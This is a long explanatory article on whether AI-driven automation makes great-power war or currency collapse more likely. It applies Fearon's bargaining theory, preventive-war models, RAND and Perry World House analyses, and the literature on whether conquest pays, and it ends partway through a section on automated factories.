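# Does AI-enabled automation make war and currency collapse more likely?

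## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Economists and scholars of international politics disagree about how an economy in which machines did most of the production would affect peace and money. The two dangers they raise most often are war between states, especially great powers such as the United States and China, and currency collapse, the rapid loss of most of a currency's value. Both have old causes unrelated to computers, so the dispute is about whether automation through artificial intelligence (AI) would make either more likely than it already is.

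People reach opposite answers mainly because automation has several effects at once. It changes what a state gains by fighting, since land, minerals and factories may be worth more to a conqueror who can work them without a skilled and willing population. It also changes what a state loses. Robots can replace soldiers, which reduces the loss of life, but a fast-growing economy has more to lose from bombs and blockades. The opportunity cost of war (what a state gives up by using people or machines to fight) grows with everything else those machines could make. Automation also affects government revenue, because most rich states rely heavily on taxing wages, which may shrink relative to the economy while profits grow. Some of these effects make war or insolvency more likely and others make them less likely, so no single effect is enough to determine the overall result.

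### Automated production and the labour share

Automated production means production in which AI and robots do most of the work that employers now pay people to do. An economy in which software drafts every contract but people still build the houses and nurse the sick does not meet this definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary by author. AGI would not lead to automated production at once, because an economy also needs enough chips, electricity and robots, and firms willing to reorganise around them.

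In late 2026, AI can do a good deal of the work that people do at a computer, but much less of other work. AI agents, programs that carry out a job over many steps, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though their results are uneven. Carmakers are testing humanoid robots, but people still do nearly all building, nursing and repair work. No country is close to fully automated production.

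The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land, is the usual measure of how much an economy depends on its workers. In most rich countries it is between half and two-thirds. The exact figure depends on how statisticians split the income of the self-employed, who are both workers and owners. Total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If automation triples output to 300 and halves the labour share to 30 percent, workers receive 90, which is 50 percent more than before, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 210. If output grew by only half, to 150, the same fall in the labour share would cut total pay to 45.

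The labour share matters for both war and money. *AGI and war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that most of the value of production now goes to people, with smaller amounts going to natural resources and physical capital. An attacker who kills or drives out a population therefore destroys most of what made the place valuable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* claims more broadly that AI which replaces labour makes human factors of production less important relative to non-human ones, and so weakens a society's incentives to care about people. The labour share also matters for public finances, because employers can withhold tax from wages before workers receive them, and few other kinds of income are as easy to tax.

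### Why states fight when fighting is wasteful

War destroys lives and wealth, and the governments that start wars know this beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what then stops two states from agreeing in advance on a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

Even if one or both states expect to gain more from a war than they lose in it, some peaceful division would leave both better off, because it would avoid the deaths and the destruction of cities. Expected gains therefore don't explain why states fight. Anarchy, the absence of any government above states, isn't a sufficient explanation either. Under anarchy nothing prevents a state from using force, but that doesn't explain why it would choose the more destructive option.

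For example, suppose states A and B dispute a province whose revenues are worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of taking the whole province, and the war costs each side 10. A's expected return from war is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so A prefers any share above 50 to fighting. B's expected return is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so B prefers any split that gives A less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general, if p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

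Automation could change the odds of victory, the costs of war or the value of the prize. Better odds for A move the range without shrinking it. If robots raise A's chance of victory from 60 to 80 percent, the range runs from 70 to 90, so B has to concede more, but both sides still do better with a deal in that range than with war. Lower costs shrink the range. If machines do the fighting and war costs each side only 2, it runs from 58 to 62. A more valuable prize has a similar effect, because what matters is the cost of war relative to the stakes. If the province is worth 400 and war still costs each side 10, the range runs from 230 to 250, which is a twentieth of the stakes instead of a fifth. Some range remains in each case, but a narrower one leaves less room for error, and Fearon suspects that it also makes the problems that cause bargaining to fail harder to solve.

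The result needs three assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the prize must be divisible, which people tend to doubt because some prizes, such as a throne, can't be shared. Fearon replies that states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals could in principle also draw lots or take turns, and where they can't, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the prize. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. The underlying problem is a lack of trust, since two states could always draw lots if each trusted the loser to accept the result.

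If a range exists, explaining a war means explaining why two governments failed to find a deal inside it or could not rely on one. Fearon gives two main reasons.

One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Governments know things about their own weapons, plans and willingness to suffer that their rivals do not. Suppose B knows something that leads it to put its chance of winning at 70 percent, while A still puts its own at 60. B now holds out for more than 60 and A for more than 50, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Sharing the information honestly would solve the problem, but a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong state may lose its advantage by explaining it. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence,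 put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russian view, because Russia would not have believed assurances about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia to stop it.

War can also happen when the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose A is unsure whether a war would cost B 10 or only 2. A can demand just under 62, which B accepts either way, or just under 70, which B accepts only if its costs are high. If A thinks it more than 60 percent likely that B's costs are high, the larger demand has the higher expected return, so A knowingly risks war. Rapid technical change probably makes such guesses less accurate. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's list to a period of very fast AI progress, argues that the amount and value of private information will probably rise as the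 underlying technologies change faster. AI might also help, for instance through arms inspections that reveal what a rival needs to know and little else. The essay predicts that the dangers will arrive before such tools are good enough for governments to trust.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. He compares two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's word. In the example, if A has a 75 percent chance of winning when it strikes first and 45 percent when B does, A will refrain from attacking only if its share is more than 65, and B only if A's share is less than 55. No division meets both conditions. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has been large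 enough to rule out every deal by itself, even in July 1914. More plausibly, it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other obstacles to agreement worse.

A power shift is a change over time in which of two rival states would win a war. It creates its own commitment problem because the rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate once it is strong. The declining state may therefore choose preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

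All of this treats each state as a single calculating actor. Fearon set aside leaders who misjudge and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he thinks the second group is very important in practice. Automation may matter a good deal in the second case, because a ruler who needs neither conscripts nor taxpayers has less reason to consider their losses. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the possibility of dictators who hope to hold power without other people's support.

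War by machine error is a different subject. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that US forces had planned to act against a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials called the operation off after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relayed CNN's account from four anonymous sources. A mistake like that could start a war whether or not machines run the economy, and it doesn't affect what automated production would give states to fight over.

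### What a currency is worth, and how it collapses

A modern currency, which is not backed by gold, has value because people expect others to accept it in the future, because the state demands taxes in it, and because the central bank limits its supply. Its value is measured by prices at home and by the exchange rate abroad, and it can collapse by either measure. The extreme case at home is hyperinflation, usually defined, following the economist Phillip Cagan in 1956, as prices rising by at least 50 percent a month. At 50 percent a month, prices multiply about 130-fold in a year.

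The best-known route to currency collapse is printing money to cover deficits. A government that spends more than it collects has to borrow the difference or get the central bank to create it. Lenders keep lending while they expect large enough future primary surpluses (revenue minus spending, excluding interest on debt). Once they stop expecting those surpluses, the central bank can either let the government default or create the money. Economists call it fiscal dominance when the central bank must keep the government solvent and so cannot control inflation, which can happen even if the bank is legally independent.

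When a government prints money on a large scale, it tends to need to print even faster later. Suppose people hold money worth 10 percent of a year's national income, and the government needs to raise 5 percent of national income by printing. It has to expand the money supply by roughly half each year, and prices rise at about the same pace. Because their cash is losing value, people hold less of it, say 5 percent of national income. The government then has to double the money supply every year to raise the same revenue, so people cut their holdings again. Past some point, no steady rate of printing raises the sum the government needs, and a government that keeps trying causes hyperinflation.

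When lenders flee a government's foreign-currency debt, the exchange rate can fall and make the debt harder to repay. A government that owes 100 billion dollars but collects its taxes in pesos owes one trillion pesos when the exchange rate is 10 pesos to the dollar. If the peso falls to 20 per dollar, the debt becomes two trillion pesos without any new borrowing, while tax receipts in pesos barely change. Lenders who expect this try to sell before others do, and their selling causes the peso to fall. Economists use the term "sudden stop" for an abrupt end to the foreign lending and investment on which a country depends. A state that borrows in its own currency, as the United States does, largely avoids this problem, but it can still print too much money.

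Destroying output also raises prices. If war or the seizure of farms and factories halves the supply of goods while people hold and spend the same amount of money, prices roughly double. A currency can survive a single jump like this. When the jump does turn into a collapse, the usual reason is that tax revenue disappears along with the output and the government prints money to fill the gap. A long war can lead to currency collapse this way, since it can wreck production and strain the budget at the same time. As long as peace holds, automation pushes prices down, because it produces more goods for the same amount of money.

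Many economic problems fall far short of currency collapse. Inflation of 8 percent a year hurts savers, but it takes nine years to halve what their money buys. A recession is a fall in output and employment, and it normally brings inflation down. A stock market crash makes shareholders poorer, but the currency may hold its value. Even a very large fall in AI shares would be only a stock market crash, unless it damaged banks, tax receipts or foreign lending badly enough to set off one of the processes above.

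### The views on war and on money

Views on war differ over which part of the bargaining problem automation would change most. Some writers hold that uneven automation invites preventive war, because a state that is falling behind may expect to be unable to resist later. Other work, such as *AGI and war*, holds that automated production makes conquest profitable again by raising the value of land and machines relative to people. A third view, opposed to both, is that nuclear weapons and the gains from growth still deter war. It relies on the secure second strike, the ability to launch a devastating nuclear response to any nuclear attack. Fearon leans towards this view. In a presentation on conflict between the United States and China, Fearon (2026) argues that neither country can plausibly invade the other, and that nuclear weapons make this unlikely to change almost regardless of their relative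 economic power. He also wrote an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it he argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, though it could put weapons of mass destruction into more hands.

Pessimists think automation weakens public finances and currencies. They expect wages, and tax revenue with them, to shrink relative to the economy, and governments under pressure from displaced workers to borrow and then print money. Optimists think automation strengthens both, because growth raises tax revenue and shrinks old debts relative to income, while abundant goods keep prices down. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments can tax the owners of machines as easily as they now tax wages.

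## The view that uneven automation invites preventive war

If one great power reaches automated production years before its rival, the rival can expect to be much weaker soon, and such a shift in power can lead to preventive war. A fast enough change in the odds of victory can cause war even if neither government is aggressive or misjudges the other, and even if automation doesn't make territory more valuable.

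### How a power shift leads to war

Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell gave this argument its standard form. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as the revenue of a disputed region, instead of dividing a province once as in the earlier example. The winner of a war would take the whole prize every year from then on. A, the declining state, would win with probability p1 if it fought this year and p2 if it fought next year or later. War costs A an amount c, measured in years of the whole prize, and δ is the weight A puts on next year compared with this one. With δ = 0.9, a prize of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10.

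If p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.5 and c = 1, A expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from attacking now. Fighting next year instead would bring it only 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. B knows this, so next year it will offer terms worth 4 and no more. Even if B hands over this year's whole prize, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A, which is less than 5, so A attacks.

A deal would have been better for both. If A received slightly more than half of the prize every year, its total would be slightly more than 5, which it would prefer to war. B would keep almost 5, whereas war would bring it 4 minus its own costs. But next year B could cut A's share to 0.4, and A would accept because war would by then be worth no more. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the side that gains strength will want to break any promise of generous terms.

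In general, A attacks when war now is worth more than the best that waiting can bring:

p1/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ·[p2/(1 − δ) − c]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

p1 − δ·p2 > (1 − δ)·[1 + (1 − δ)·c]

With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.6 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.11, and A attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.54 within a year. With c = 3, the threshold is about 0.52. Tripling the cost of war lowers the threshold so little because A would also bear the higher cost if it fought next year, so B would not need to offer it as much then.

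The formula holds only if war has positive value for A both this year and next. If the damage to A from a war would exceed the value of five years of the whole prize, A won't start one at p1 = 0.6, however steep its decline, because B can offer it this year's prize instead. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is in effect that the damage from a war between great powers would be well above that limit.

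The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose A's odds drop from 0.6 to 0.3. If this happens within a year, A attacks. If it happens evenly over ten years, B can keep the peace by giving A 0.77 of the prize in the first year and slightly less each year, down to 0.5 in the tenth year and 0.2 after that. At p1 = 0.6 and c = 1, A tolerates a fall of up to about 5.5 percentage points a year, so the same total fall leads to war if it takes five years but not if it takes six. Even a slow decline requires large concessions from B. Half the prize would satisfy A if its odds were going to stay at 0.6. Because they are falling, B has to concede about three-quarters at first, just as its own prospects are improving, and a confident government may refuse.

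In this model, a state near the peak of its power tolerates less decline than a weaker one before it attacks. With odds of 0.9 and c = 1, a fall of just over two points a year is enough to make A attack, because A already receives most of the prize and B can offer little more. A may also attack if it expects the cost of war to rise, even if its odds stay the same. If B's automated forces will raise A's cost from 1 to 3 by next year, a war now is worth 5 to A and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

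One weakness of the model is its assumption that one war settles everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is serious for automation because if A destroys B's data centres and B rebuilds them in three years, A faces the same rising rival again, probably a more hostile one. Preventive war makes sense only if it would keep B weak for a long time, and that might require A to occupy a large country or strike it repeatedly.

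### How uneven automation could shift power fast enough

The simplest way automation could shift power is through faster growth. Suppose the economy of the first state to automate grows by 30 percent a year while its rival's grows by 3 percent. After three years, the leader's economy has doubled relative to the rival's, and its military spending can do the same without taking a larger share of national income. In an essay for the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists the prospect of a massive gap in growth rates as one of several that could lead a state to strike first.

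Higher spending takes time to improve the odds of victory. In the same collection, Fearon points out that turning an idea for a weapon into one that can be used requires engineering, production and training. So even very fast growth might take several years to change the military balance, and the rival would see much of the build-up as it happened. In the model, a decline that slow need not lead to war if the leader is willing to share its gains.

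Most recent writing is about a faster route, in which AI itself produces new weapons, crippling cyberattacks or highly effective propaganda. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", which is one state's ability to get the outcomes it wants across every form of power indefinitely. Such an advantage would reduce the rival's later odds almost to zero. It would also remove the usual penalties for breaking a promise. A state that tears up a treaty today risks losing trade and allies, but a state with this advantage might need neither. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, because the leader would need to be nearly safe from retaliation, but they argue that the fear of it could still cause a war.

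Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this reasoning against Americans who want to race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The case for racing depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a rival that was losing the race would have good reason to attack. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the winner to dominate the world and the loser to do nothing to prevent it, but it is much weaker against people who expect the winner's advantage to be modest or brief.

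### How likely a preventive attack is

The most systematic assessment comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that affect the risk and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions but generally refers to preventive attacks, which include strikes short of war.

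In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from the revised report: the nature of the expected power shift, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, their costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first and third correspond to the falling odds and the cost of war in the model. The second addresses Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection, since an attack with only a brief effect isn't worth its cost. The fourth concerns the model's assumption that the stronger state will use its strength to take as much as it can. Canada, for example, has a far stronger neighbour but has not considered attacking it to forestall worse terms. According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to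 arrive quickly and to last.

The risk of preventive war may be higher after the first country builds AGI than before, even though a state about to lose the race looks more desperate than one that has just won it. In the model, a state with a monopoly on AGI has high odds of victory now and would lose a great deal if its rival caught up, and the rival can offer it little that it doesn't already have. War would probably also do it less damage while the monopoly lasted.

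*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, treats war as one of three dangers, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and air strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war between the United States and China, and an AI race would raise the stakes there.

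The first of these reasons for doubt may not last. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But this slogan does not go as far as saying that the loser will lose its independence, and only that belief would justify risking nuclear war.

Espionage probably makes preventive war less likely. Brundage argues that AI companies cannot yet stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work, so by default other states won't be far behind the United States. They would still need enough computing power to run what they stole. In the model, a follower that can copy the leader within months suffers a shallower and shorter decline, and has less to gain from a war. Better security at AI companies, though desirable for other reasons, could therefore make a rival more anxious.

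A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), uses game theory to model the rivalry between the United States and China. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation gives the fastest growth in this model, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike or repeated play makes the rivalry less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate in such games. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers common to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The model shows which assumptions produce conflict, but it can't give the probability of war because its conclusions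 depend on the payoffs Root assigns.

### What leaders believe, and whether a faster race is safer

A government decides on war using its own estimate of its future strength. This is the central point of an essay for Perry World House by Karl Mueller of RAND. He regards preventive attack as the main way a race for AGI could lead to war, and argues that leaders' expectations of AGI's effects matter more to deterrence than the real effects. In the example, A attacks if its leaders expect its odds to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, even if the odds would in fact have stayed at 0.6. The opposite error keeps the peace, at least for a time, because a state that fails to notice its decline has no reason to act.

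The available evidence suggests that China's leaders do not currently expect a steep decline. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China will watch American AI closely and will probably be able to learn what is happening inside American projects. It also says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then put it to better use. These views could change quickly after a visible breakthrough,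 so they are weaker evidence about the years when automation might become widespread than about the present.

Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. He doubts that the American government can do much to prevent such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims and have more influence than the government on what people believe.

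If beliefs matter this much, it might help to replace uncertainty with facts as soon as possible. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for this in the Perry World House collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology will do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in data and code. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period, provided that governments could follow it through published test results, the size of computing facilities and similar signs. AGI might then help to prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

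Brundage thinks the speed of change is itself dangerous. He writes that companies under competitive pressure already give outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas some once held models back for months. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to build contacts between their armed forces. With AI, the strategic position might change within weeks or months, and a government that thought it was approaching a point of no return might strike on incomplete information.

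They also expect different timetables. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable task that a person can do on a computer, and do it better and more cheaply. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so shortening it further would gain little.

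Kreps addresses a different part of the bargaining problem from the one that causes preventive war. Better information prevents wars that arise because two states disagree about their chances, but it doesn't make promises credible. It can also make war more likely, because if A's odds are about to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, A is more likely to attack if it knows this. A faster race also makes the same total shift happen in fewer years. Brundage therefore has the better argument on preventive war, except where speed and openness would bring both countries to AGI at about the same time. Kreps acknowledges that openness is hard to achieve, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage.

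### Threatened sabotage and resilience

One proposed remedy is to stop any state from getting far ahead. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Mazarr describes it, if a state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage its project. They might secretly degrade the training of its AI systems or, as a last resort, damage its data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not make the attempt. In the model, the threat is meant to prevent the steep fall in A's odds that would otherwise give A a reason to go to war.

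Mazarr criticised the idea in a 2025 commentary with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, and his later essay repeats the main objections. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Spies could hardly provide information reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack. A state might also reach superintelligence before a rival attacked, and could then block the attack. This last objection applies mainly if the proposal's assumptions are correct, since Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, none of which would give one country control over the others.

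His most important objection is that the proposal reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Mutual sabotage requires both sides to stay ready to strike first, on ambiguous evidence. The commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The danger is greater if both sides think a small covert attack is safe. Mueller argues that large strikes on a great power are relatively easy to deter, because the attacker could not hide and the victim would have strong reasons to retaliate. An attacker that expects to escape blame is much harder to deter. Threatening only to damage the attacker's AI in return may not help either, since a state that is losing the race might gladly give up some of its own AI to set back its rival's.

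A less provocative remedy is to make AI facilities hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand attacks and counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. According to Clark, the revised RAND report likewise favours dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres. Mazarr combines such resilience with mutual pledges not to attack AI projects and with enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Protection is expensive, and companies have little reason to slow their progress to pay for it. Protection also does not stop the rival's relative decline. A rival that could no longer delay the leader with a limited strike would have to choose between accepting a weaker position and starting a larger war. Most states would probably accept the weaker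 position, but a government that expected to lose its independence might not.

### Whether the leader can make its promises credible

Patell and Guest propose that the United States address the commitment problem directly by giving other countries good reason to believe that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They identify two obstacles. Incentives for restraint that look large today may be trivial for a country whose economy and power have grown enormously. The promise also may not last, because leaders change and great power may change what they want.

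Because of these obstacles, most of the usual ways of making a promise credible fail. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Spending money to demonstrate good intentions doesn't work either, because a state that plans to dominate the others gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack in the meantime, so it will spend just as much.

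Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a state loses only if it breaks its word, such as assets in escrow. In the model's example, B gains about 0.1 a year by cutting A's share from a half to 0.4, which adds up to the value of about one year's whole prize over all future years. A deposit larger than that would make B keep its word. If A's odds fell to 0.1 instead, B could cut A's share to nothing, and the deposit would have to exceed five years of the whole prize. Whoever held it would also have to be strong enough to stop B from taking it back. Escrow could therefore work for a moderate shift in power, but it becomes less practical as the advantage grows.

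The leader could also try to make domination impossible by building AI that lacks the necessary abilities or refuses to help. This would solve the problem completely if it worked, but the technical difficulties are severe. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Foreign governments would need proof that the United States had no secret systems. Ordinary scientific research by AI might lead to weapons anyway, and one generation of AI might help build a successor without the same limits. More modestly, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. That would send a signal, but a later government might be able to remove the text.

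Restraint is more promising if it only has to reduce a rival's fear. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones come true. It then sees a 12.5 percent chance of disaster. Measures that halved the third probability would lower the total to about 6 percent, which might be low enough to make war against a nuclear power look like the worse risk. The measures could also be temporary if the rival expected to catch up within a few years.

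## The view that automated production makes conquest profitable again

Another argument is that automation could make war more likely by making plunder profitable again. Rich countries are bad targets for plunder today because most of their income depends on the cooperation of skilled people. If machines produced that income instead, a conqueror might be able to take it.

### The argument in *AGI and war*

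*AGI and war* is a reply to the economist Garett Jones, who suggested on Twitter that the behaviour of today's strong countries is reassuring about superintelligence. They could destroy weak countries and take their wealth, but they find it better to trade, so a far more powerful AI might also prefer to trade. The post accepts that trade is the better choice for strong countries today. The United States might easily defeat Mexico, but an occupier would find Mexicans hard to control, the rest of what Mexico has isn't worth the trouble, and the United States already benefits from Mexicans' work through trade.

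According to the post, AGI would change this. Once a machine can do a person's job, the person's wage falls to what the machine costs to run, so people live off their property instead. Property, such as a mine or a robot, is easier to steal than labour because using it doesn't require a worker's consent. In the post's most extreme case, the United States annexes Mexico, kills the population, destroys Mexico's AI systems and installs copies of its own. It gains the land and minerals and loses little trade, because the new AI systems produce about as much as the old inhabitants did.

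The post is short and hardly considers what it would cost to invade a country and hold it. It also relies on wages collapsing, which may not happen. As long as some necessary jobs still need people, competition for those people can keep their wages up even if machines do everything else. A weaker version of the argument needs only a fall in the labour share, which would increase the part of output that a conqueror could take without anyone's cooperation.

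### How much a conqueror could collect

An invented example shows how much the labour share might matter. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and a conqueror can seize all its property but must pay the usual wages to get any work from the population. The conqueror collects at most 40 a year if the labour share is 60 percent, and at most 90 if it is 10 percent.

Any real conqueror would get less. Suppose the fighting destroys 30 percent of the country's productive capacity, sabotage and stoppages remove a fifth of what remains, and a garrison costs 20 a year.

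| Conqueror's yearly gain | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 40 | 90 |
| After destruction | 28 | 63 |
| After sabotage | 22.4 | 50.4 |
| After paying the garrison | 2.4 | 30.4 |

Automation slightly more than doubles the ceiling, but it multiplies the final gain by more than twelve because the garrison costs the same in both cases. If the invasion cost 200, the conqueror would need about 83 years to recover that money without automation and less than seven with it. But if the war destroyed 70 percent of capacity and sabotage halved the rest, even the automated economy would yield only 13.5 a year, less than the garrison costs.

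The labour share can also mislead, because it measures what workers earn, not how much output would stop without them. If much of the remaining wage bill goes to the engineers who keep the power grid running, nearly all production could stop if they left.

Machines are also worth less to a conqueror than you would expect from their earnings, because a state can build more of them at home. If the robots and data centres in the conquered country earn 60 a year but would cost only 150 to replace, seizing them saves the conqueror 150, which wouldn't repay an invasion costing 200. A state can't build more copper deposits, so the argument for conquest is strongest where land and minerals earn a large part of the income.

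### The older debate about plundering modern economies

In the 1990s, when advanced economies depended far more on human labour than automated ones would, political scientists debated whether conquering them could be profitable. The common view was that a nationalistic population would strike, work slowly and sabotage production until occupying a modern country cost more than it brought in. Peter Liberman called this the quagmire view and disputed it in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He examined five occupations of industrial societies: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, Nazi-occupied Western Europe, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He concluded that sufficiently ruthless conquerors, such as the Nazis, could suppress resistance and extract a great deal. He blamed the occupier's lack of ruthlessness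 in the cases he judged unprofitable, which were Belgium and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation.

Liberman also argued that modernisation makes plunder easier. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had claimed that a high-technology economy needs personal computers, photocopiers and a free press, which an occupier would have to forbid because they also spread subversive ideas. Liberman replied that video cameras and computerised records help the police as well. He added that because few people in an advanced economy farm, an occupier can make the population choose between working and starving.

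Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the invasion and any sanctions or retaliation by other countries, though he agreed that these usually make conquest unprofitable. His claim is therefore about the last row of the table, before subtracting the 200 spent on the invasion. More recently, in *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine*, Kosenko and Liberman (2025) doubt that the war-torn regions under Russian occupation will become economic assets for Moscow.

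*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) is the fullest reply to Liberman's book. Brooks objects partly to the evidence. Liberman could study only countries that a conqueror had already defeated and controlled, and the qualities that make a country easy to defeat also make it easy to hold. France fell quickly in 1940 and gave the Nazis relatively little trouble afterwards. Britain might have been much harder to exploit, but the Nazis never occupied it. The only case after 1945, the Soviet empire, also fits Liberman's thesis badly, since a 1988 report estimated that the Soviet Union was subsidizing its Eastern European allies by 17 billion dollars a year. Brooks grants that Liberman refuted the assumption that every modern population will resist effectively.

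More importantly, the reply holds that conquest may be unprofitable even when nobody resists. When a country's wealth is mostly in its people's skills, a conqueror can't ship it home as the Soviets shipped machinery out of East Germany. Some of the most skilled people will escape. Investors won't finance risky new products under a ruler who may confiscate the profits. An occupier also has to supervise workers to stop them shirking, but it is hard to tell whether an engineer is idle or thinking, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.

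Firms had also spread production over many countries. An invader that captured a car industry used to get nearly everything needed to make a car. By the 1990s it might get only the transmission factory, while the engine and body panels came from elsewhere. It would then have to build the missing plants, convert others or buy the parts abroad, probably under sanctions. It could try to sell the transmissions, but the foreign carmaker would look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the captured plant, which would soon be out of date. Firms also increasingly shared research through alliances with foreign competitors, so a conqueror might get only part of a technology. Brooks doesn't think any of these obstacles is decisive alone, and he applies the argument only to the most advanced economies.

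### What an automated factory changes

Suppose an invader captures a factory where robots do nearly all the work. The chips come from Taiwan, and a company in a third country runs the AI that directs the robots over the internet.

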